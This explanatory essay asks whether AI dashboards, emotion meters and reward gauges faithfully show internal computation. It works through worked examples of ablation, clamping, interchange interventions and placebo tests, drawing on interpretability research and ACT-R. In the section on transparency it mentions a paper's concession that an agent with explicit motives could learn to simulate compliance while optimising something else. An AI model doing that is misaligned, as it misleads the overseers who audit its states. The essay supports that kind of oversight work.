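# Do displayed internal variables show what an AI system computes? Dashboards, emotion meters, reward gauges and the tests of their faithfulness

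## What would it mean for a display of internal state to be faithful?

Some AI systems display their internal state to users. A companion program may have a mood meter, a simulated character may have a bar for fear or hunger, and a language model may print a train of thought before it answers. Designers offer these displays to help people understand, predict and correct what the system does, but they can only do so if they track what the system computes. It is hard to tell from the screen whether they do. Ordinary machines have the same problem. An indicator light at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a simple example that had serious consequences.

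### The light at Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out, as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the valve and through a let-down line that the operators were using to drain water.

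The light was working correctly. It showed that the command to close the valve had been sent, but its circuit did not detect the valve's position. It had been added to the control room after an incident a year earlier in which the valve had also stuck open, so its purpose was presumably to warn of this failure.

A second instrument misled the operators even though it was accurate. The gauge for the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure not to boil, showed the water level rising. The operators inferred that the whole system had plenty of water and cut back the emergency pumps. But water in the reactor was turning to steam, which pushed the remaining water up into the tank, and the core was close to being uncovered. If the operators had left those pumps running, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve open.

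After the accident, *Task II.D* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called on every plant with an operating licence, and every applicant for one, to provide control-room position indicators for their relief and safety valves. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, evaluated one way to check a valve, using a sensitive acoustic sensor fixed to the valve or the pipe beside it. An open valve with steam rushing through it makes far more noise than a shut one, so the sensor detects the flow itself, regardless of the command sent to the valve.

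### Terms

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design of memories, drives and decision rules that produces an agent's behaviour. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of such designs, describes each one by the same chain: the state it uses, the trigger, the control action, the resulting change of state, and what the system learns. In ACT-R, a long-established architecture for modelling human thought, the contents of several small buffers start a competition among rules, and a number called utility determines which applicable rule wins. Utility is an internal variable, a quantity that a system holds while it computes. A display is anything that presents an internal variable to a person, such as a dial, bar, label or line of text.

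Neural networks also have internal variables, but programmers don't define and name them individually. A network's activations are the numbers it computes at its intermediate layers. (In ACT-R, an activation is instead a number attached to a memory that affects how fast the system retrieves it.) A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is favourable or hostile. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) proposes chatbot dashboards based on such readings.

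Ablation means removing or disabling a component to see what changes. Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to a network's activations to strengthen or weaken a property they represent. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer.

### Four ways to wire a number to behaviour

Here *v* is the displayed variable and *b* is what the system does. The two can be connected in four basic ways, and everyday software has examples of each.

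- *v* drives *b*. A spam filter gives each message a score and moves the message to the junk folder if the score passes a threshold.
- *v* and *b* share a cause. When a message arrives, a phone raises the number on the mail icon and plays a chime. The number and the chime go together every time, and neither produces the other.
- *v* comes afterwards, from *b*. A backup program finishes its run and reports that it copied 312 files and skipped four.
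- *v* has no connection to *b*. Some progress bars advance on a timer, whatever the installer behind them is doing.

In all four cases, a user watching the screen sees a number that changes while the system acts. Even the timer looks right if the installation takes about as long as the programmer guessed. Changing the number shows how the cases differ. Setting the spam score to zero sends the message to the inbox, but setting the number on the mail icon to zero doesn't stop the next message from sounding the chime, and rewriting the backup report doesn't copy any files. Most later tests of faithfulness are refinements of this method.

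The classification applies to one step at a time, because a by-product of one step can become a driver of a later one. If tomorrow's backup reads today's report to find the four skipped files and retry them, the report drives tomorrow's run although it did not affect today's. Many agents work in such loops, so a variable that has no effect within a step may still affect later steps.

At Three Mile Island, the same command controlled both the valve and its indicator light, so the two agreed only as long as the valve responded to the command. EPRI's acoustic sensor is more useful to a plant operator because it responds to what the valve has done. A variable that drives behaviour is therefore not always the best thing to display. An operator who needs to know what a machine is doing wants a reading of the result, but someone trying to work out why an agent turned hostile, or whether it is about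 to do so again, wants the variable that produced the hostility. A mood meter invites this second use.

### Faithful and plausible

Researchers who study explanations of machine-learning models distinguish between how convincing a display is and how correct it is. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. For example, a developer might train a separate text generator to explain a model's decisions, using explanations written by people as examples. The generator will learn to sound like a person explaining a decision, but that training doesn't tie its text to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg think such an explanation may be the worst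 case of all in a courtroom, where a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might mistake a persuasive account of it for the model's actual reasoning.

They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A user survey therefore measures plausibility, and so does a test of how well people perform with the explanation in front of them. They support the second claim with an imaginary case in which a system highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

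The example is contrived, but it shows that the fault lies in the claim that the highlighted words were the reasons for the answer. The highlights do indicate whether the answer is right, and they would make a good gauge if they were relabelled as a confidence light.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the process it explains, so it loses information and will diverge from that process for some inputs. Such inputs can nearly always be found, so a yes-or-no standard would reject nearly every method without identifying which are good enough to use. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might work well for judging the sentiment of film reviews but badly for answering questions. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open how to measure the degree of faithfulness.

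The argument is convincing for anything that summarises. It is weaker for a gauge that copies a single number, because a program can copy one number exactly every time, so any discrepancy is a bug. But even an exact copy can mislead, as the pressurizer gauge did, so for displays of internal variables it helps to divide faithfulness into parts.

### Four questions to ask of a display

Readout accuracy means that the displayed value equals the value inside the system. Causal role means that changing the variable changes what the system does. Label validity means that the variable does what its name leads a reader to expect. Coverage is how much of what determines the system's behaviour appears on the display.

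Take a guard in a video game with a bar marked "fear" above its head. The program keeps a number between 0 and 100, adds 20 each time the guard takes a hit, lets the number sink slowly in between, and makes the guard run away once it passes 70. The bar shows the number, and nothing else decides whether the guard runs. Small changes to the program break the display in different places:

| Change to the program | Readout accuracy | Causal role | Label validity | Coverage |
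|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bar redraws only every ten seconds | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| The rule for running reads the guard's health, and no rule reads the fear number | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Above 70 the guard charges at the player and never runs | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| The guard also runs when it has no ammunition, when an officer calls a retreat, and at random one time in ten | passes | passes | passes | fails |

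In the row where no rule reads the number, the label fails along with the causal role, because "fear" implies an effect on behaviour. The label "recent hits" would fit the same unused number, since it implies only a record. The more a name implies, the more the variable has to do for the name to be accurate. Fear in a person causes flight, but it also affects attention, memory and tone of voice. The guard has none of these further effects, so even in the original program the label is accurate only on a modest reading of the word.

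More coverage can make a display harder to read, a drawback the other three do not have. The control room at Three Mile Island had both too little coverage and too much. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments ran off their scales. But more than 100 alarms also went off early in the accident, with no way to silence the unimportant ones, and Craig Faust, one of the operators, later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. A display that included everything that determines a system's behaviour would be as hard to read as the system itself. Designers have to leave most of it out, so the test of coverage is whether the omitted information would have changed the reader's mind.

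### Two opposed starting points

One camp holds that an architecture with explicit variables is transparent by construction. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) argues that an agent's motivation should consist of explicit, persistent variables that causally constrain which action it selects, and that the agent's written descriptions of itself are no substitute. *COGENT* (2026), an architecture for simulating how people use software, similarly aims to make cognitive processes explicit and open to inspection. Researchers can edit the memory, set the simulated user's attributes or replace whole modules, and then examine the consequences.

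When a programmer has written a variable into the code, anyone with the code can look up where the displayed number comes from and which rules use it. If those rules are also explicit, they can check both the readout's accuracy and the variable's causal role by reading the code. If the variable feeds into a language model that then chooses the action, the code shows only that the model received the number, and whether the number affected the choice is an open question.

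The other camp holds that a readable display proves nothing about the process beneath it. Lipton (2016) already made much of this case in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separating transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives information about a model without necessarily exposing its mechanism. Transparency can mean several things. A model is simulatable if a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure, such as whether anyone can prove that it settles on a unique solution.

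These distinctions weaken the claim that a system can be transparent by construction. Lipton denies that rule-based systems are intrinsically interpretable, since an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. An architecture with 300 named variables may be decomposable in principle even though no person could simulate it. Named parts also lack fixed meanings. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A reader who sees only the vaccination weight could therefore draw opposite conclusions from two models of the same disease.

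Lipton warns that developers who tune post-hoc explanations to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, be training them to mislead. He discusses a system in which an agent chooses actions and a second model turns the agent's state into a verbal account of its strategy. The second model learns from explanations that human players gave, so its text may sound plausible without describing the agent's decisions accurately. Lipton still thinks post-hoc explanations can be informative. A diagnostic program can help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if this doesn't show how the program works, and people's accounts of their own decisions are post-hoc explanations too. He wants anyone who claims interpretability to say which kind they mean and give evidence for it.

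Later work has made the harsher version easier to defend. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) finds that few post-hoc methods give consistently faithful explanations. Popular methods that rank the parts of an input by importance are more faithful for some tasks and models than for others. The paper also expresses strong scepticism about probes.

A robot in *Behaviora* (2026) shows how the two starting points apply to the same display. The robot's internal behaviour is an explicit sequence of components, which the demonstration presents as "inner speech". For one component, the robot says that it is not fully certain of the distance and will check once more before touching. Its designers prepared the sentences in advance. Someone from the first camp will point out that a real component of the program triggers each sentence. Someone from the second will answer that a listener hears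 a robot that estimates its own uncertainty, and that a prewritten sentence is no evidence that it does. Both are right, because the first is describing where the display comes from and the second is describing its label.

The burden of proof remains in dispute. Jacovi and Goldberg put it on the builders, arguing that a claim of inherent interpretability is unproven until tested and should face the same tests as any post-hoc method. There is a precedent in attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights some words of its input more than others. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation of what the model relied on, but later studies cast doubt on that. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* concedes that a system with explicit motives could learn to simulate compliance while optimising something else, and recommends keeping the system's states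 and actions open to audit. The paper presents a partly formalised design but no complete implementation, so nobody has yet run that audit.

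## Which tests separate a working variable from a decorative one?

Changing a displayed number is the way to find out whether it drives behaviour, but the most obvious methods of changing it can mislead.

### Four agents with the same fear meter

A game character meets a series of threats. Each has a level *d* that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The program copies *d* into a variable *F*, and a bar labelled "fear" shows *F* on the screen. Four versions of the character differ only in their rule for running away:

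- Agent A flees if *F* > 0.5.
- Agent B flees if *d* > 0.5.
- Agent C flees if 0.5*d* + 0.5*F* > 0.5.
- Agent D flees if the larger of *F* and *d* exceeds 0.5.

Because *F* always equals *d*, each rule amounts to fleeing when the threat is above 0.5. All four agents flee half the time, from the same threats, and the correlation between fear and flight is 0.87 for each, even though A uses only fear to decide and B doesn't use it at all.

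We can tell A, B, C and D apart by clamping *F*, which means holding it at a chosen value while *d* varies and the rest of the program runs as usual. With *F* held at 0.3, A never flees, because 0.3 is below its threshold. The clamp doesn't affect B, which flees half the time. C flees when 0.5*d* + 0.15 > 0.5, which requires *d* > 0.7, so it flees from 30% of threats. In D, the clamped fear is too low to trigger flight, so the decision depends on *d* and the agent flees half the time. With *F* held at 0.9, A and D always flee, B still flees half the time, and C flees whenever *d* > 0.1, which is 90% of the time.

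Let *Y* be 1 if the agent flees and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of moving fear from *f*₀ to *f*₁ is then

E[*Y* | do(*F* = *f*₁)] − E[*Y* | do(*F* = *f*₀)]

where E is the average over all threats. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and marks a value that an experimenter has imposed, as opposed to one that happened to occur. The distinction matters for B. Among encounters where *F* happens to be 0.9, B always flees, but if someone sets *F* to 0.9, B flees half the time.

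The table gives the flight rate at four clamped values, and the effect of moving from 0.3 to 0.9.

| Agent | *F* = 0 | *F* = 0.3 | *F* = 0.5 | *F* = 0.9 | Effect, 0.3 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.0 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 0% | 30% | 50% | 90% | 0.6 |
| D | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |

Ablation is the most familiar experiment of this kind, and in a program it usually means setting the variable to zero or to its average. It can miss a variable that affects behavior. In the *F* = 0 column, D flees from the same threats as before, yet raising fear to 0.9 makes it run from everything. The threat level reaches D's decision by two routes, and either is enough to trigger flight. An experimenter who only set fear to zero might therefore wrongly conclude that the meter was decorative. A null ablation shows only that the system behaves the same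 without the variable under the test conditions.

The replacement value matters too, as C shows. When C's fear is set to zero, the agent never flees, so the variable looks as important as A's. But with fear set to the average of 0.5, C flees from exactly the threats it would have fled from anyway, so the variable seems to have as little effect as B's.

Ablation can establish a causal role but can't rule one out. Clamping *F* at several values shows how behaviour changes with it, which helps test the label by showing whether more "fear" produces more flight. Clamping also tests coverage, because any behaviour that still varies while *F* is fixed must depend on something else, and it checks the readout, since the bar should move to the clamped value. Correlation can show that a display is useful for prediction, but not whether the variable has a causal role. *Causality is Key for Interpretability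 Claims to Generalise*, a 2026 paper, uses Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions to identify cases in neural network research where claims about control rest on weaker evidence.

Reading the code would show whether a variable is working or decorative in these four agents, but not in an agent whose actions a language model chooses. The lesion study of ReCoN-Ipsundrum, a hand-built architecture, also uses ablation, and tests of a written chain of thought apply the same logic to text.

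### The dispute over attention

Doubts about attention weights as explanations led to a well-known argument over how to interpret a null result. Researchers had been printing the weights as heat maps over a text to show which words had produced an answer. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested that reading in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry a running state.

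Jain and Wallace first tested whether attention agrees with other measures of importance, as it should if it marks the important words. One such measure is how much the output changes when a word is left out, and another is how much it changes when the word is altered slightly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, attention in a recurrent network agreed with the slight-alteration measure at about 0.37 for film reviews, and at 0.08 to 0.13 for telling posts about hockey from posts about baseball. A simpler network that averages its word representations scored about 0.65 on both tasks. Jain and Wallace suspected that the difference came from the recurrent network's running state, which already contains information from other words by the time the network assigns a weight to a word's position.

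"Attention is not Explanation" changed models' attention weights while holding everything else fixed. For each text, it shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and in many cases the output barely moved. It also searched for the most different set of weights that would leave the output almost the same, within 0.01 for classification tasks. For one hostile film review, the original heat map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes. When a patient had the disease, a few words seemed to be decisive, and moving attention away from them changed the answer.

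Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that some of these tasks could not settle the question. They trained networks with attention fixed at uniform weights and compared their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, with those of networks that learned their attention weights. For news articles, the score was 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with uniform attention. Learned attention therefore contributed little to that task, and rearranging it could prove little. For diabetes, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

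They also objected that Jain and Wallace had found a separate alternative for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce such weights. So they trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible. These adversarial networks succeeded, although their weights differed less from the originals than those found text by text. The researchers then used each set of weights in a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On diabetes, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, 0.503 with the adversarial weights and 0.404 with uniform ones. The original weights evidently contained information about which words mattered. On anaemia, however, the adversarial weights did just as well as the originals.

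Both papers' findings stand because they address different questions. Jain and Wallace showed that different heat maps are often compatible with the same prediction, which is a good reason not to read any one of them as the cause. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights are not arbitrary. The flat response to shuffling is ambiguous in the same way as D's response to ablation, since it can mean that the weights are unused or that the network has the same information by other routes. The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* still described the debate as unlikely to end soon, and noted that changing attention weights without retraining can bias the test.

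### Swapping values between runs

An interchange intervention replaces a variable's value in one run with its value from another. In this example, the character faces a threat of 0.3 in one run and 0.8 in another. When the mild encounter is repeated with the fear value from the severe one, A, C and D now flee, but B doesn't. In the opposite swap, with a threat of 0.8 and a fear of 0.3, only A stays put.

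The next table covers all pairs of threats, where threats below 0.5 count as mild. The last column gives the share of swaps in which the hypothesis "the agent flees if *F* > 0.5" correctly predicts what the agent does.

| Agent | Mild threat, fear from a severe one: now flees | Severe threat, fear from a mild one: no longer flees | Agreement with the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
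| B | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| D | 100% | 0% | 75% |

B scores 50% even though the hypothesis is completely wrong about it, because in half of all pairs the two threats fall on the same side of 0.5 and the swap makes no difference to any agent. A score means little unless it is compared with this floor. C and D get the same score for different reasons, which are visible only in the separate columns. Comparing decisions run by run also matters, because A's overall flight rate is still 50% after the swaps even though half of its decisions have changed.

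The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). A simple algorithm is an abstraction of a complicated system if matching interventions on the two produce matching results. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses interchange intervention accuracy, the score in the last column, as a measure of faithfulness. In practice, researchers look for an approximate match when they study large networks, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains.

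This is the most informative of the tests because the hypothesis must specify what the variable does. It therefore tests both the variable's causal role and the validity of its label, at least for the part of the label that can be written as an algorithm. "Flees when *F* is high" is easy to write that way, but most of what people mean by fear is not. The shortfall from 100% gives some idea of how much the hypothesis leaves out.

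No programmer has defined *F* in a neural network, so researchers first have to find it. Distributed alignment search does this by rotating a layer's activations into new coordinates. It trains the rotation until swapping a chosen block of coordinates changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. Several of the problems below come from this search.

### Placebo controls

A character's fear meter can be tested against a shuffled display, which shows values from other encounters, much as a drug is tested against a placebo. A player who predicts flight whenever the bar passes halfway is right every time with the true bar but only half the time with the shuffled one. If players find the character just as understandable with the shuffled bar, their ratings are a response to the presence of a bar, not to the values it shows.

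The control tests whether the display carries information about the current encounter, so it mainly tests readout accuracy and doesn't test causal role. B's true bar outperforms a shuffled one by as much as A's does, because fear in B is still an excellent predictor of flight.

A placebo can also replace the system behind the display. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. The researchers scrambled a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and redrew the map each time. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. Maps made with GradCAM or with plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, did change. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave practically the same picture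 however much of the network was scrambled. Their maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without any training.

Some of the results could mislead someone judging by eye. For two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been reset to random weights. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The gradient maps changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

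A method that fails such a check on one task may pass it on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. With a single object in the picture, even a random network may produce a map that looks right. The result of a check therefore applies to a method together with a task, and Jacovi and Goldberg recommend a similar approach to faithfulness in general.

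Placebos are also useful for testing newer methods such as sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, few of them active at once, which researchers then label with concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were fixed at random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 when used to detect properties of the text, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit the model's behaviour. The last comparison is the most worrying, because editing is a causal test. The trained features may still be meaningful, but these scores aren't evidence that they are. Control tasks apply the same idea to probes, using meaningless labels.

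### Backup pathways

Large language models seem to acquire backups in training, whereas Agent D's is written into its rule. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to teach it redundancy.

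The remedy is to remove the main route first and then look for the backup. If D's rule can no longer read *d*, deleting fear takes its flight rate from 50% to zero, which reveals fear's hidden role. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does the same in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Earlier work had identified three heads that copy the right name into a sentence and eight that back them up. When the experimenters removed heads one at a time, the backups looked unimportant, with a 0.60 chance of ranking above another head in importance, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When they removed the three main heads first and ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance increased, that chance rose to 0.94.

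However, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent self-repair comes from counterweights that are always active, rather than from backups. Suppose that one component adds 10 points to an answer's score and another always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds. Deleting the first lowers the score by only 6 points, because the subtraction disappears too. The network seems to have recovered the other 4 points, but no backup has switched on. The paper also treats each replacement value as a dose. Zero and the average deliver different doses, as they do for agent C, and some doses push the model outside its normal range.

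Even a successful ablation doesn't show whether other pathways also contribute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, points out that researchers who find one real pathway can't easily tell whether it is sufficient or one of several. Most methods for tracing pathways explain the choice of a single token (a word or piece of a word), so a mood that builds up over a long conversation is much harder to trace.

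### Values the system never meets

In normal use, *F* always equals *d*. Any clamp that changes an agent's decision must break that equality and put the program in a state it has never been in. An interchange intervention uses values from real runs but has the same problem, because it can combine a fear of 0.8 with a threat of 0.3, which never occur together in normal use.

Clamping a variable can make it seem to drive ordinary decisions when it doesn't. Suppose an agent E normally decides by *d*, as B does, but its programmer, worried about faulty threat sensors, added a rule that E should go by *F* whenever *F* and *d* differ by more than 0.2. E never flees when *F* is clamped at 0.3 and always flees when it is clamped at 0.9, exactly as A does. Yet in ordinary play the rule never operates, and E always decides by *d*. A smaller change to *F* distinguishes the two agents. Raising it by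 0.1 in every encounter makes A flee from 60% of threats, while E still flees from 50%.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that neural networks face this problem routinely. If a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin, an experimenter could combine the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point, (*r*, 0), with the vertical coordinate of the topmost, (0, *r*). Both points are normal, but the combination, (*r*, *r*), lies √2 × *r* from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that something similar happens for nearly every shape if an experimenter tries enough swaps. They also checked three popular techniques, including distributed alignment search, and all three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

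Whether a deviation from natural activations matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Some deviations are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others activate a pathway that is normally inactive, as the clamp does in E, and the output may then seem to confirm the hypothesis. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding to the search a penalty for straying from natural activations. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the altered activations closer to normal without loss of accuracy. They present the method as a first step. For a simple gauge, an easy precaution is to try small changes before large ones.

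### Interventions that work through a dormant route

A search for a variable can also assemble one that the network doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1, which equals *x*. The third value carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, which means it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

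In a run with *x* = 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and in a run with *x* = 5, they are (5, 0, 5). Copying the third value from the *x* = 5 run into the first run makes the output 5, as it should. An experimenter could instead patch along the direction that combines the first two values equally. Patching along a direction **v** of length 1 means adding (*p*₅ − *p*₁)**v** to the first run's activations, where *p*₅ and *p*₁ measure how far each run's activations extend along **v**. With **v** = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the difference *p*₅ − *p*₁ is 4/√2, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two values. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

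So the swap has worked perfectly without changing the value that carries the signal. A dial wired to this direction would show something that plays no part in the result in normal use, but this would be hard to detect. The dial would follow the input through the disconnected value, and turning it would change the output through the dormant one.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. They searched one layer and found a direction that, when patched, removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Patching the whole layer instead raised the preference by 8%. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, its effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, had an effect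 of 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference, and kept most of that effect after the same removal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects faithful directions, such as the small network's third hidden value, which carries the signal. Without the part of that direction that the output ignores, the patch yields 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect. They add that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failed search, not an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their graded measure on the grounds that several components often share a job, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself. They also conceded that the distinction between illusory and faithful directions is artificial in the small network,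 since a different choice of coordinates turns one into the other.

Wu and colleagues are right about the algebra, and losing most of an effect in this way does not by itself show that a direction is decorative. The comparison with the whole layer is stronger evidence. If patching one direction within a layer changes the answer but patching the whole layer doesn't, the single-direction patch has probably separated components that normally cancel out or activated one that is normally inactive. This comparison is also easy to run, and anyone who builds a gauge to display a direction in a network ought to report it.

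### Mappings that fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Distributed alignment search normally allows only linear maps, such as rotations, between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer can produce every output, and that the network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order. They consider these assumptions reasonable for real models.

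The theorem proves only that a map exists, so they tried to learn such maps from data. On the task with Mary and John, flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. The maps also aligned the algorithm with trained models that were too small to do the task. On a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, random networks reached over 80%, though one of the algorithms for that task stayed near 50%, apparently because the map was too small. A network can therefore get a perfect score without computing the algorithm, because a sufficiently flexible map can do the computation itself and make it look like the network's.

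Linear maps gave better evidence. In the largest language model tested, with 410 million parameters, their match became nearly perfect only after full training, improving at roughly the pace at which the model learned the task. This is a reason to require simple maps, but some networks seem to store information in ways that a linear map would miss. Linear maps can also link causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable that the researcher is looking for, as *Parasite Features* (2026) shows. With a somewhat more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

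Another 2026 paper, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, adds that even exact agreement between network and algorithm under every matching intervention doesn't establish where in the network each variable is. This is a serious gap for a dashboard, because a dial has to be connected to a particular place. The 2026 position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* audits ten studies in the field and asks researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal conclusions. One such assumption is how complex the map is allowed to be. Researchers should report it with the score that the same search achieves on an untrained copy of the network.

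None of this affects the fear meter in the game, because its programmer chose where *F* would be stored. In a hand-built architecture, the experimenter doesn't have to search for the variable before clamping it.

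## Do the named variables of a hand-built cognitive architecture do what their names say?

In ACT-R, one internal variable explicitly determines what the program does next. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes ACT-R as the most widely used architecture in psychology, with about 1,000 publications, so its variables have had more scrutiny than most.

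### Utility in ACT-R

An ACT-R model stores its skills as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". When several rules match, the one with the highest utility fires. Gall and Frühwirth (2014), in *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R*, give the formula by which ACT-R 6.0 learns each rule's utility:

*U*(*n*) = *U*(*n*−1) + α[*R*(*n*) − *U*(*n*−1)]

Here *U*(*n*) is the rule's utility after its *n*th use, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. *R*(*n*) is the reward minus the time between the choice of the rule and the reward. ACT-R can subtract time from reward because it measures reward in units of time, as the effort a person would be willing to make to get it. Each update moves the utility a fraction α of the way towards *R*(*n*), much as value estimates change in reinforcement learning.

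*Utility Learning* (2020), a set of notes on ACT-R, describes a task in which the model has to make a stick of a given length. One rule, "overshoot", starts with a stick that is too long and saws it down. Another, "undershoot", starts with a short stick and adds to it. Suppose both rules have a utility of 0, α is 0.2, and the model picks overshoot. Two seconds later the stick is the right length, and a reward of 10 arrives. *R* is 10 − 2 = 8, so the utility of overshoot becomes 0 + 0.2 × (8 − 0) = 1.6. A second, identical success raises it to 1.6 + 0.2 × (8 − 1.6) = 2.88. If the successes continued, the utility would approach 8.

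The program adds random noise to the utilities before it compares them, so a rule with a low utility still gets an occasional try. The chance that rule *i* fires is approximately

P(*i*) = exp(*U*ᵢ/*t*) / Σⱼ exp(*U*ⱼ/*t*)

where the sum covers all matching rules and *t* sets the amount of noise. With *t* = 1, the model picks overshoot 83% of the time after one success and 95% after two. If an experimenter changes the 1.6 to −1.6, that share drops to 17%. The experiment takes one line of code, since a programmer using the Python version of ACT-R can set a rule's utility by hand in the rule's definition, as terry (2009) explains.

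A gauge wired to the stored utility would therefore show the number the model uses to choose an action, without the added noise. Because of that noise, the model would still pick the rule with the lower reading 17% of the time after one success, even though the gauge is accurate. A reader would also need to know which rules match, because a rule with a utility of 50 does nothing unless its conditions are met.

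The variable's name is less accurate than its connection to the program's choices would suggest. When a reward arrives, ACT-R credits every rule that has fired since the previous reward, giving the most credit to the most recent rules. Suppose a rule for glancing at the clock happens to fire half a second before a reward of 10. Its *R* is 9.5, more than the 8 given to the decision that solved the problem. Someone comparing the two gauges would conclude that glancing at the clock was the more useful step. The program's choices may not suffer, since the two rules apply in different situations and so don't compete.

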